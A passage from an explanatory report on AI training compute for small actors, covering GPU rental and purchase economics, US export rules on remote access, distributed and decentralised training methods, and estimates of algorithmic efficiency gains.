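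These times leave out the costs of cooling, repairs, interest and space for a loud machine that uses as much power as several homes, all of which would lengthen them. Few small actors keep their hardware busy all the time, which also delays payback. Someone who uses an RTX 5090 for four hours a day would need about eight years to recover the 2026 price. At GPUTable's lowest offer of 14 cents an hour, it would take eleven years even with constant use.

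Resale can make buying cheaper than renting, though. Renting an H100 for a year at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600. Buying one, running it for a year and selling it costs less if it sells for more than about half its purchase price. Refurbished H100 servers are offered at 76% of the price of new ones, so buying in 2026 looks attractive to anyone with the capital and a year of steady work. But a seller would get less than the asking price, and a buyer, unlike a renter, bears the risk that used prices could fall quickly once Nvidia's next chips arrive in large numbers in 2027.

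Buying looks worse in China. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a quote of 3.4 million yuan (roughly $500,000) for an H100 server, or 40 months of rent at the highest local rate. SMM cautions that a single quote doesn't establish a market price.

### Customer checks and the law

A cloud provider knows who pays for a machine and can close the account, while the seller of a graphics card usually has no further contact with the buyer. This makes the rental market an obvious place for governments to look for misuse. Large clouds usually ask for a payment card and give new customers little or no access to powerful GPUs until they apply for it. Some rental marketplaces have fewer requirements and accept cryptocurrency.

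In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Supporters of such checks argue that investigators need a name to trace an attack back to, and that banks have long had similar duties. But an identity check doesn't reveal what a customer is computing, and criminals can use stolen identities. Honest customers also lose some privacy, and American providers could lose business to foreign ones with looser checks. The checks are weaker still when customers rent their computing power out to others, because the provider may know only the original customer.

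US export controls covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent one in Malaysia. In September 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let the Commerce Department control remote access too, but the Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on 16 November 2026, using its existing powers over exports. Under the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in China, or in one of about twenty other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The exporter has to keep records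 of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule covers intermediaries that train models for them.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in trillions of bit-operations per second. An H100 reaches about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, 750. Renting that many for a year at $2.35 per chip-hour costs about $15 million. These chips could repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-V2's in under six weeks. The rule therefore affects modest organisations in the restricted countries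 but hardly any individuals or small groups anywhere.

The case for the rule rests on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia has sales at stake, but the worry that foreign customers will turn to other suppliers is reasonable. Enforcement is also uncertain. SMM publishes daily rents for H100s around Shanghai, even though the US restricted exports of such chips to China in October 2022.

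Renters elsewhere may benefit from the rule, at least for a while. In the note that Parekh describes, SemiAnalysis expects chips meant for Chinese customers in Southeast Asia to end up in American data centres, as shipments of new AI chips rise from an estimated 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

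## Splitting a training run across many machines

Someone who rents a thousand GPUs can't train a model a thousand times as fast as with one. Training adjusts the model's parameters in a long series of steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, so the GPUs can share only the work within a step. That work is calculating from a batch of text how each parameter should change (these values are called gradients), and the GPUs have to exchange their results before the next step.

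Those exchanges are slow compared with the arithmetic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026), a report on training over the internet, gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second for links between GPUs in one server and tens of gigabytes a second for links between servers in a data centre. An internet connection of a few hundred megabits a second is about a thousandth as fast as the links between servers. The GPUs also have to wait for the slowest one and for repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

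### Four ways to divide a step

| Method | What each machine holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a full copy of the model and part of the batch | gradients for every parameter | once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | a slice of each parameter matrix | partial results of multiplications | after every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | a few consecutive layers | the output of its last layer, and gradients on the way back | whenever a piece of the batch crosses to the next machine |
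| Expert parallelism | some of the model's "experts" | the data for each token, to the experts that will process it and back | in every layer that has experts |

Data parallelism is the simplest method. Each machine calculates gradients for its own part of the batch, and then every machine needs the average of these gradients. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each of *M* machines has to receive at least 2(*M* − 1)/*M* numbers per parameter, or nearly two when *M* is large. Some versions also divide the stored parameters among the machines to save memory.

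Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across processors, which must exchange data constantly, so engineers normally keep it inside one server. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but a machine that holds the last layers sits idle until the first layers have finished. To keep all the machines busy, engineers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another. Expert parallelism works only for models like Beam, which use a small part of their parameters for each token.

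Large runs combine these methods. The developers of Falcon-180B used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs (64 × 8 × 8). Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that combining methods helps because the traffic from each grows roughly with the number of ways it splits the work, while the number of GPUs is the product of all three.

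### The critical batch size

The obvious way to use more GPUs is to increase the batch size, which works up to a point. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction for the whole dataset, and a bigger batch reduces the noise. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough that doubling the batch doubles the computation but barely improves the step.

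Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose formula Epoch AI cites, found that the largest batch that trains efficiently grows with the number of training tokens *D* as 17.75 × *D*^0.47. For a trillion tokens, that is about 8 million tokens per batch. Ten times as much data allows a batch only about three times as large, so the run needs more than three times as many steps.

Data movement eventually limits how large a training run can get in a fixed time. A bigger run needs more GPUs to finish in the same time, but the batch size doesn't grow as fast as the number of GPUs, so each GPU gets a smaller piece of each matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *d* × *d* matrices takes about 2*d*³ operations and moves about 3*d*² numbers. As *d* shrinks, the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data movement, and at some point the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data.

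Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated where that point lies for a run of three months. Epoch AI gives their result as 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, though the paper itself rounds it to 10²⁸. Larger runs are possible but waste more and more of the hardware. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP they become impossible, because of the delay before each message arrives:

1. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange results about four times per layer in each step. At 9 microseconds per exchange and 120 layers, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many GPUs there are.
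2. Three months therefore have room for about 1.8 billion steps.
3. With 4 million tokens per step, the model sees about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model of nearly 400 trillion parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Both numbers come from a theoretical model, since testing them would take millions of GPUs. The lower one is quite sensitive to the batch size. With Zhang and colleagues' batch-size formula instead of the paper's more cautious assumption, efficiency starts to fall only at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Faster chips don't necessarily raise the limit, and the H100's is lower than the A100's because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and network did.

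Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 40 times less than even the lower threshold. The modest organisation's $100 million buys a run about 300 times smaller than that threshold. Data movement may eventually slow frontier training, but small actors will run out of money long before they reach this limit.

### Sixty-four GPUs on ordinary networking

A small group has a more basic networking problem, because cheap rental offers often don't include fast links between servers. Renting 64 H100s, in eight servers, for three months at $2.35 per GPU-hour costs about $330,000. This yields 2 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, but utilisation would be lower without fast links.

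Training a model of 7 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, with data parallelism and batches of 4 million tokens, takes 6.6 seconds of arithmetic per step. Each server then has to send and receive about 24.5 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients, which takes almost 20 seconds over an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits a second. With that delay, the 64 GPUs do the work of only 16. At 100 gigabits a second the exchange takes 2 seconds, and the software can overlap much of that with the arithmetic by sending the first gradients while the GPUs are still calculating the rest.

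A renter with a limited budget should probably ask about the network before negotiating the price per GPU. A group that can't get fast links might do better with fewer GPUs in one server, a smaller model, or one of the methods below. Hardware failures matter less in a run this small. At the rate Meta experienced, 64 GPUs would run for about a month between interruptions, though cheap machines may be less reliable than Meta's.

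### Training over the internet

If slow links were good enough, people could pool their own computers instead of using a data centre. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this decentralised training, in which many owners contribute machines. They distinguish it from distributed training, in which one company spreads a run over several of its data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Both use the same techniques, but a big company can also pay for dedicated fibre between its sites.

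Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how much slow internet connections would limit training without any special techniques. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 steps. At that connection speed, uploading and downloading a 32-bit gradient for each parameter would take about 8 days per step, so the run would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange were limited to ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters.

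#### Communicating less often

The most important remedy is DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same parameters *θ* and its own share of the data.
2. Each one trains alone for *H* "inner" steps and ends up with slightly different parameters *θₘ*.
3. Each calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = *θ* − *θₘ*.
4. The participants average these differences and treat the average as a gradient in one "outer" step. The outer step has momentum, meaning that it keeps part of the direction of earlier outer steps.
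5. Everyone takes over the new parameters, and the next round begins.

Simply averaging the participants' parameters, without the momentum, gives a clearly worse model. With *H* = 500, the participants communicate 500 times less often, which cuts the 5,000 years to ten. The resulting model is only slightly worse than with ordinary training.

The efficiency loss grows with the number of participants, though, because their copies of the model drift apart between outer steps. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments by Charles and colleagues that going from one participant to eight is equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants would need six times the computation of a normal run. Nobody has tried DiLoCo at that scale, so the sixfold figure is an extrapolation.

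The group with 64 GPUs might accept such a loss. If its eight servers exchange data every 30 steps instead of every step, the GPUs spend 91% of their time computing, even over the 10-gigabit links. Once their output is divided by 1.5 to account for the loss, they do the work of about 39 GPUs instead of 16.

#### Sending fewer and shorter numbers

Participants can also compress what they send. Quantisation means rounding each number, for example from 32 bits to 4, which would bring the ten years down to a little over one. Sparsification means sending only the largest changes. Both lose information, so each participant keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes. Small but persistent changes therefore add up until they are sent.

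In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) split the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and send only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072. This makes each transmission about 146 times smaller, and the machines communicate only every 30 steps.

#### Communicating while computing

In basic DiLoCo, all participants stop training to communicate, and the method doesn't lower peak demand on the connection. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, lowers the peak by dividing the parameters into fragments and synchronising them at different times. Participants keep training while a fragment is being sent and incorporate the result a few steps later. Together with sending the data as 4-bit numbers, these changes reduce the bandwidth needed about 100-fold.

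*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, describes a method that removes the waiting as well. A central program collects updates from whichever participants are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. For a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism between two sites needs 183 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. The new method needs 3 gigabits a second, or 0.75 with 4-bit updates. Google reports about the same model quality as with ordinary training, which is more encouraging than Epoch AI's factor of 1.5.

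Google, unlike the hobbyists, wants to split training runs so that chip failures waste less capacity. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year, a conventional run spent 40% of its capacity on useful work, while one split into 16 independent parts spent 86%. As Kryś and colleagues point out, large companies can quickly adopt any technique that improves decentralised training, so these methods don't necessarily bring small actors closer to the frontier.

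#### Dividing the model

All these methods still require every participant to hold the full model. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 1.3 terabytes, while a good gaming card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Pipeline parallelism solves this by giving each participant only a few layers. It also needs less communication relative to computation as models grow, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data passed between layers but quadruples the arithmetic.

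The start-up Pluralis Research used this approach for Pluralis-8B. Each passage of 4,096 tokens produces about 340 megabits of data at the border between two participants, which would take 1.7 seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis designed the model so that this data can be compressed about 100-fold, which cuts the sending time to 17 milliseconds. Several participants hold copies of the same layers. Every 20 steps, they average a random 5% of their parameters in the background, which requires sending about 0.5 gigabits per layer instead of 10.

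#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than initial training does. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which a computer can do alone once it has a copy of the model. In the asynchronous version, the computers use a model that is typically two to five steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for the newest parameters.

In 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model further with reinforcement learning, using attempts generated on more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much computation as the training. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they caution that the cause may be reinforcement learning in general. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional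 cluster.

Sending out the updated model can also take a lot of bandwidth. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, says it has cut these updates from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes without losing any information. The source is *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* on TAO Daily, an enthusiasts' site that is only passing on the company's claim.

### What the runs produced

The last column of the table gives the cost of the same computation on rented H100s, at 40% utilisation and $2.35 an hour.

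| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines at one time | Rental equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | $98,000 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 17 servers with 8 B200s each | $780,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 60 contributors' GPUs and 44 from Pluralis | $50,000 |

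A small group with $1 million could have paid for any of these runs alone, so none of the decentralised training projects has yet gathered more computation than one small actor could buy. Decentralised training could still be useful to people who have hardware but no money, or who can't find a cluster to rent.

INTELLECT-1 showed that the method works, but the model was weak. In Lidin and colleagues' comparison, it scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, while Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B, trained on twice as many tokens, scored 41.7%. Consilience, a partly trained 40-billion-parameter model from another decentralised project, scored 24.2%, no better than guessing.

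Covenant-72B did much better. It was trained on a little over half as many tokens as LLaMA-2-70B but scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 67.1% against 65.6%. LLaMA-2-70B was ahead on five of the other six tests, in some cases by several points. Training data improved a lot after 2023, which probably explains part of the result. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

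Lidin and colleagues report that the participants' GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. Utilisation is usually measured as a share of peak speed, and by that measure it was roughly 24%, since each server processed about 11.8 million tokens in every 20-minute round. The claim that this works on ordinary connections also needs a caveat, because the run may have used much faster ones. By the paper's compression figures, each participant sends about 2 gigabytes per round and downloads some 37 gigabytes when 20 take part. At the stated limit of 500 megabits a second, the download alone would take ten minutes, yet the paper gives an average of 70 seconds for all communication. The numbers fit if the limit applied to each of a server's eight GPUs, but few homes have a connection that fast or a server with eight B200s.

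Anyone with such a server could join without permission, so the project had to guard against bad contributions. A program tested whether each participant's update improved the model on small samples of text. It penalised updates that helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, since this suggested copying. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the idea of pooling home computers. The run used 330 machines over 40 days, most of them with consumer GPUs, and they joined and left constantly. Avraham and colleagues report that it was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 run. The network did the work of only about 22 H100s at 40% utilisation. Pluralis supplied over 40% of the GPUs running at any one time, including all those for the first and last layers. The run stopped at 60,000 steps, although its learning schedule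 was set for 154,900.

### Can decentralised training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier runs. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

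Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to prevent this, because developers haven't yet combined most of the available techniques. It does doubt that they can gather enough hardware, and it uses two earlier projects to judge how much they could realistically gather. One of them, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. Over 100 days, that would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run. This estimate is generous because it assumes full utilisation. Kryś and colleagues also warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads.

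The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, has about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same investment in AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. Even at the upper end of that range, they would not catch up with the frontier before 2030.

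Developers are more hopeful. Avraham and colleagues argue that an enormous amount of hardware sits outside the big clusters and that people will contribute it if they share in the model's value. In their design, each participant holds only part of the model, and a planned extension would stop anyone from extracting the whole, so users would have to pay the network for access. The Pluralis-8B run had room for 60 contributors at a time, and about two-thirds of the 612 computers that applied never got in. But 612 is small next to the 280,000 GPUs that Folding@home had at its peak, so this interest is weak evidence that a network could reach the frontier.

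The business model also denies outsiders the main benefit that Epoch AI expects from decentralised training, because they can't download the model and run it themselves if nobody can extract the parameters. In the 2026 run, the protection against extraction didn't apply to Pluralis, because it had machines holding every part of the model.

Progress since the forecast looks slower than the trend. For training compute to keep growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, someone would have to finish a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant AI has since left Bittensor, the blockchain network that coordinated its run. The successor project, Teutonic, plans a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a vendor's blog, but the model described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* has 10 billion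 parameters. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports that another Bittensor project, Orion 100B, claims more than 65% of a data centre's training efficiency in an early run.

Open projects can also ask for donated computing power. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a run on computing power from a single donor, the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and Marin plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

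Even modest decentralised runs matter to governments because training spread across many owners' machines is harder to monitor than training in a few large data centres.

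## Doing the same with less computation: algorithmic efficiency

Covenant-72B roughly matched a 2023 Meta model after training on little more than half as much text. Better methods and better data can explain this, but faster chips and networks can't, because they don't change how much a model learns from each token. Despite the name, much of the gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from data.

To measure that gain, researchers fix a level of performance and compare the FLOP that models from different years needed to reach it. If one model needed 10²³ FLOP and another needed 10²² two years later, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. A run's effective compute is its physical FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. In practice, few models reach exactly the same performance, and many developers don't disclose how many FLOP they used. Newer models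 also tend to be both larger and better designed, so researchers have to separate the two effects.

### Where the savings come from

Most of the estimates in the table come from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which combines new experiments with figures from earlier papers. The range for balancing size and data is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and the figure for distillation is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

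| Source of gain | What changes | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | modern transformers replace LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another | 8- to 29-fold in small tests |
| Optimiser | a better rule for turning gradients into parameter changes | less than 2-fold |
| Balance of size and data | smaller models train on more text for the same FLOP | 2- to 4-fold |
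| Mixture of experts | each token uses only some of the parameters | about 2-fold |
| Data quality | developers filter out poor text | up to 3-fold between most older web datasets |
| Distillation | a model learns from a stronger one | more than 30-fold in one early case |

Efficiency gains from different innovations don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the innovations they had tested, they measured a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold.

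Distillation matters most to small actors, because someone else pays for the stronger model. It works as follows:

1. In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the model learns only that "Canberra" came next.
2. The stronger model, or teacher, gives a probability for every token it knows, perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 6% for "Sydney" and almost nothing for "banana".
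3. The smaller model, or student, makes its own predictions for the same text. Its error is −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's.
4. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this error. Each token now carries information about all the alternatives, so the student needs fewer of them.

This version requires the teacher's probabilities, which usually means having its parameters. A cruder version trains the student on the teacher's written answers as ordinary text, which requires only a paid account. Sellers of closed models generally forbid this in their terms when the student would compete with their models.

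DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the computation needed to copy a capability but does little for a developer who wants to go beyond the best existing model.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues starts from a formula for a language model's loss:

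*L* = *E* + *A*/*N^α* + *B*/*D^β*.

*E* is the error that no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* grow. The study assumes that better methods make each parameter and token more effective by a constant percentage each year, and fits those percentages to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The FLOP needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to 3. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

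The method treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this could bias the results. If companies with unusually good methods choose to use less data, small datasets go together with good models, and the fitted formula gives too little weight to data and too much to the passing of time. Controlled experiments put *β*, the weight on data, at about 0.37, but the fit gives 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means the estimated growth rate is nine times too high, and a yearly gain of 2.7-fold would shrink to about 12%. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass. The bias could also run the other way, if the companies with the best methods have the largest datasets.

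*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single capability score *C* and relates it to training FLOP *F* by *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* measures the benefit of more computation and *b* the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the FLOP needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). With Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, the factor is about 6.

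The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone gives a yearly gain of 4-fold, and the third gives 20-fold. The full range for the yearly gain is 1-fold to 50-fold.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a dozen score levels on an index of ten tests. For each level, Scher selected the models that reached it with less training FLOP than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them. The median line shows the required FLOP falling 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights shows it falling 57-fold. Individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold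 a year, and some are fitted to only two or three models.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that a few wasteful models had inflated the result. When Scher excluded the two Shah named, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median didn't change. Shah withdrew that objection and agreed that 3-fold is too low for this kind of progress. He still thinks Scher's figures are too high, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests.

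Ho, who led the other two studies, now guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, counting all training, and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

### Why matching a model is cheaper than being first

The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of progress. Ho mainly estimates how fast methods improve at the frontier, while Scher estimates how fast others catch up to a level that someone has already reached.

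The first developer to reach a capability level has no stronger model to distil from and has to learn what works by expensive trial and error. Followers know that the level is reachable, can often read how, and can train on the leader's outputs. They may also be trying to build the smallest model that reaches the level, while the leader wants the highest score and accepts some waste. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated FLOP, a gap too large to be explained by a week of improvement in the field's methods.

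Followers can also shift computation from training to inference. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training FLOP and scored higher. But it uses so many tokens to reason before it answers that it costs more to run.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find a similar split among 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, computation explains 80–90% of performance, and the training FLOP of the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Efficiency matters much more for less capable models. The FLOP that major developers needed for a modest score on the MMLU-Pro test fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹. At 40% utilisation and $2.35 per H100-hour, such a run's cost fell from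 about $205,000 to $4,100, which an individual can afford.

An individual may not know how to get the same results with less computation, though. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The rest of the gain came largely from companies' own know-how. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its computation as small developers did, the largest advantage in the study. Its small Phi models learned from a lot of synthetic text, so distillation probably accounts for part of that advantage.

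Scher and Shah forecast how much compute it would take to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp one year after its release. Training this Chinese model, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to be enough, and Shah expected 3 × 10²³. At H100 rental prices, the cost would fall from $6.2 million to between $310,000 and $490,000, which would bring such a run within a small group's budget. The forecasts are hard to check because the makeup of the index changes over time.

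### Gains that appear only in large runs

Some methods save a larger share of computation on larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the computation needed at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

A new training method saves proportionally more computation in larger runs if its error falls more steeply with computation than the old method's. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as *C^−a* with the old method and as *C^−b* with the new one, where *C* is the computation in FLOP and *b* is larger than *a*. Ignoring constants, the new method needs *C*^(*a*/*b*) FLOP to match the old one's result with *C*, so it reduces computation by a factor of *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*). If *b* is 20% larger than *a*, that factor is ten times as large for a run that uses a million times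 as much computation.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences by training LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformers' loss fell more steeply than the LSTMs' as the models were scaled up. Transformers with and without the refinements introduced after 2017 had almost the same slope, so those refinements save about the same share of computation in a small run as in a large one.

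When the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, the total saving over an LSTM is 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes 352-fold, the better balance of model size and data 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's progress may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise found that methods that work at any scale cut computation by at most 3.5-fold, and that the biggest advances needed large amounts of computation.

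Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. But their small runs use far less compute than any small actor would. An H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds. An individual with $10,000 can buy 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is nearly half the amount at which the saving reaches 3,360-fold. That is enough to get most of the benefit of transformers. Small actors would miss only the savings that appear above their budgets. The experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so they can't show how large those savings are.

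The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Ever larger mixture-of-experts models gain 63% in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs, but their compute saving over ordinary transformers of the same date stays constant at 2-fold. A small group that already uses transformers and can't afford larger training runs gets nothing from the 63% yearly gain.

There is also evidence of efficiency gains that don't need large-scale training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired the published training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of the same years, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about $16 of H100 time. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to absorb poor text. Even so, the combined gain was 1.57-fold a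 year, well below the usual estimate of 3-fold.

Epoch AI estimates a faster gain in efficiency, 2- to 5-fold a year, for a larger training run. It compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, from 2020. Both took about the same amount of training computation, which a small group could afford, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, though OpenAI may have distilled it from a larger model.

Past efficiency gains in small runs may also understate what is possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that most gains have depended on scale but suggests that developers found such methods because they were planning larger runs. With tighter budgets, they might have found more methods that work in small runs. For a small actor who trains from scratch on public data, an efficiency gain of 1.5- to 3-fold a year seems a reasonable guess, and a good teacher model could raise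 it considerably.

### What the cheapest headline prices cover

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation would cost about $5.4 million at 40% utilisation and $2.35 per GPU-hour, so the reported figure is believable.

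But DeepSeek says in its report that the price excludes earlier research and experiments. Including those would bring the computing cost to between $6.7 million and $22 million, before salaries, based on Cottier and colleagues' ratios. DeepSeek also already had expensive hardware. The 2,048 chips it used would have cost about $60 million at the H100's price of $30,000 each, and SemiAnalysis estimated its total spending on servers at $1.6 billion.

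DeepSeek's V3 scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, but OpenAI's newer o1 was already better at reasoning. Training V3 took about a sixth of the FLOP estimated for GPT-4. DeepSeek used answers from one of its own R1 reasoning models in the last stage of training. It has acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it didn't add them deliberately.

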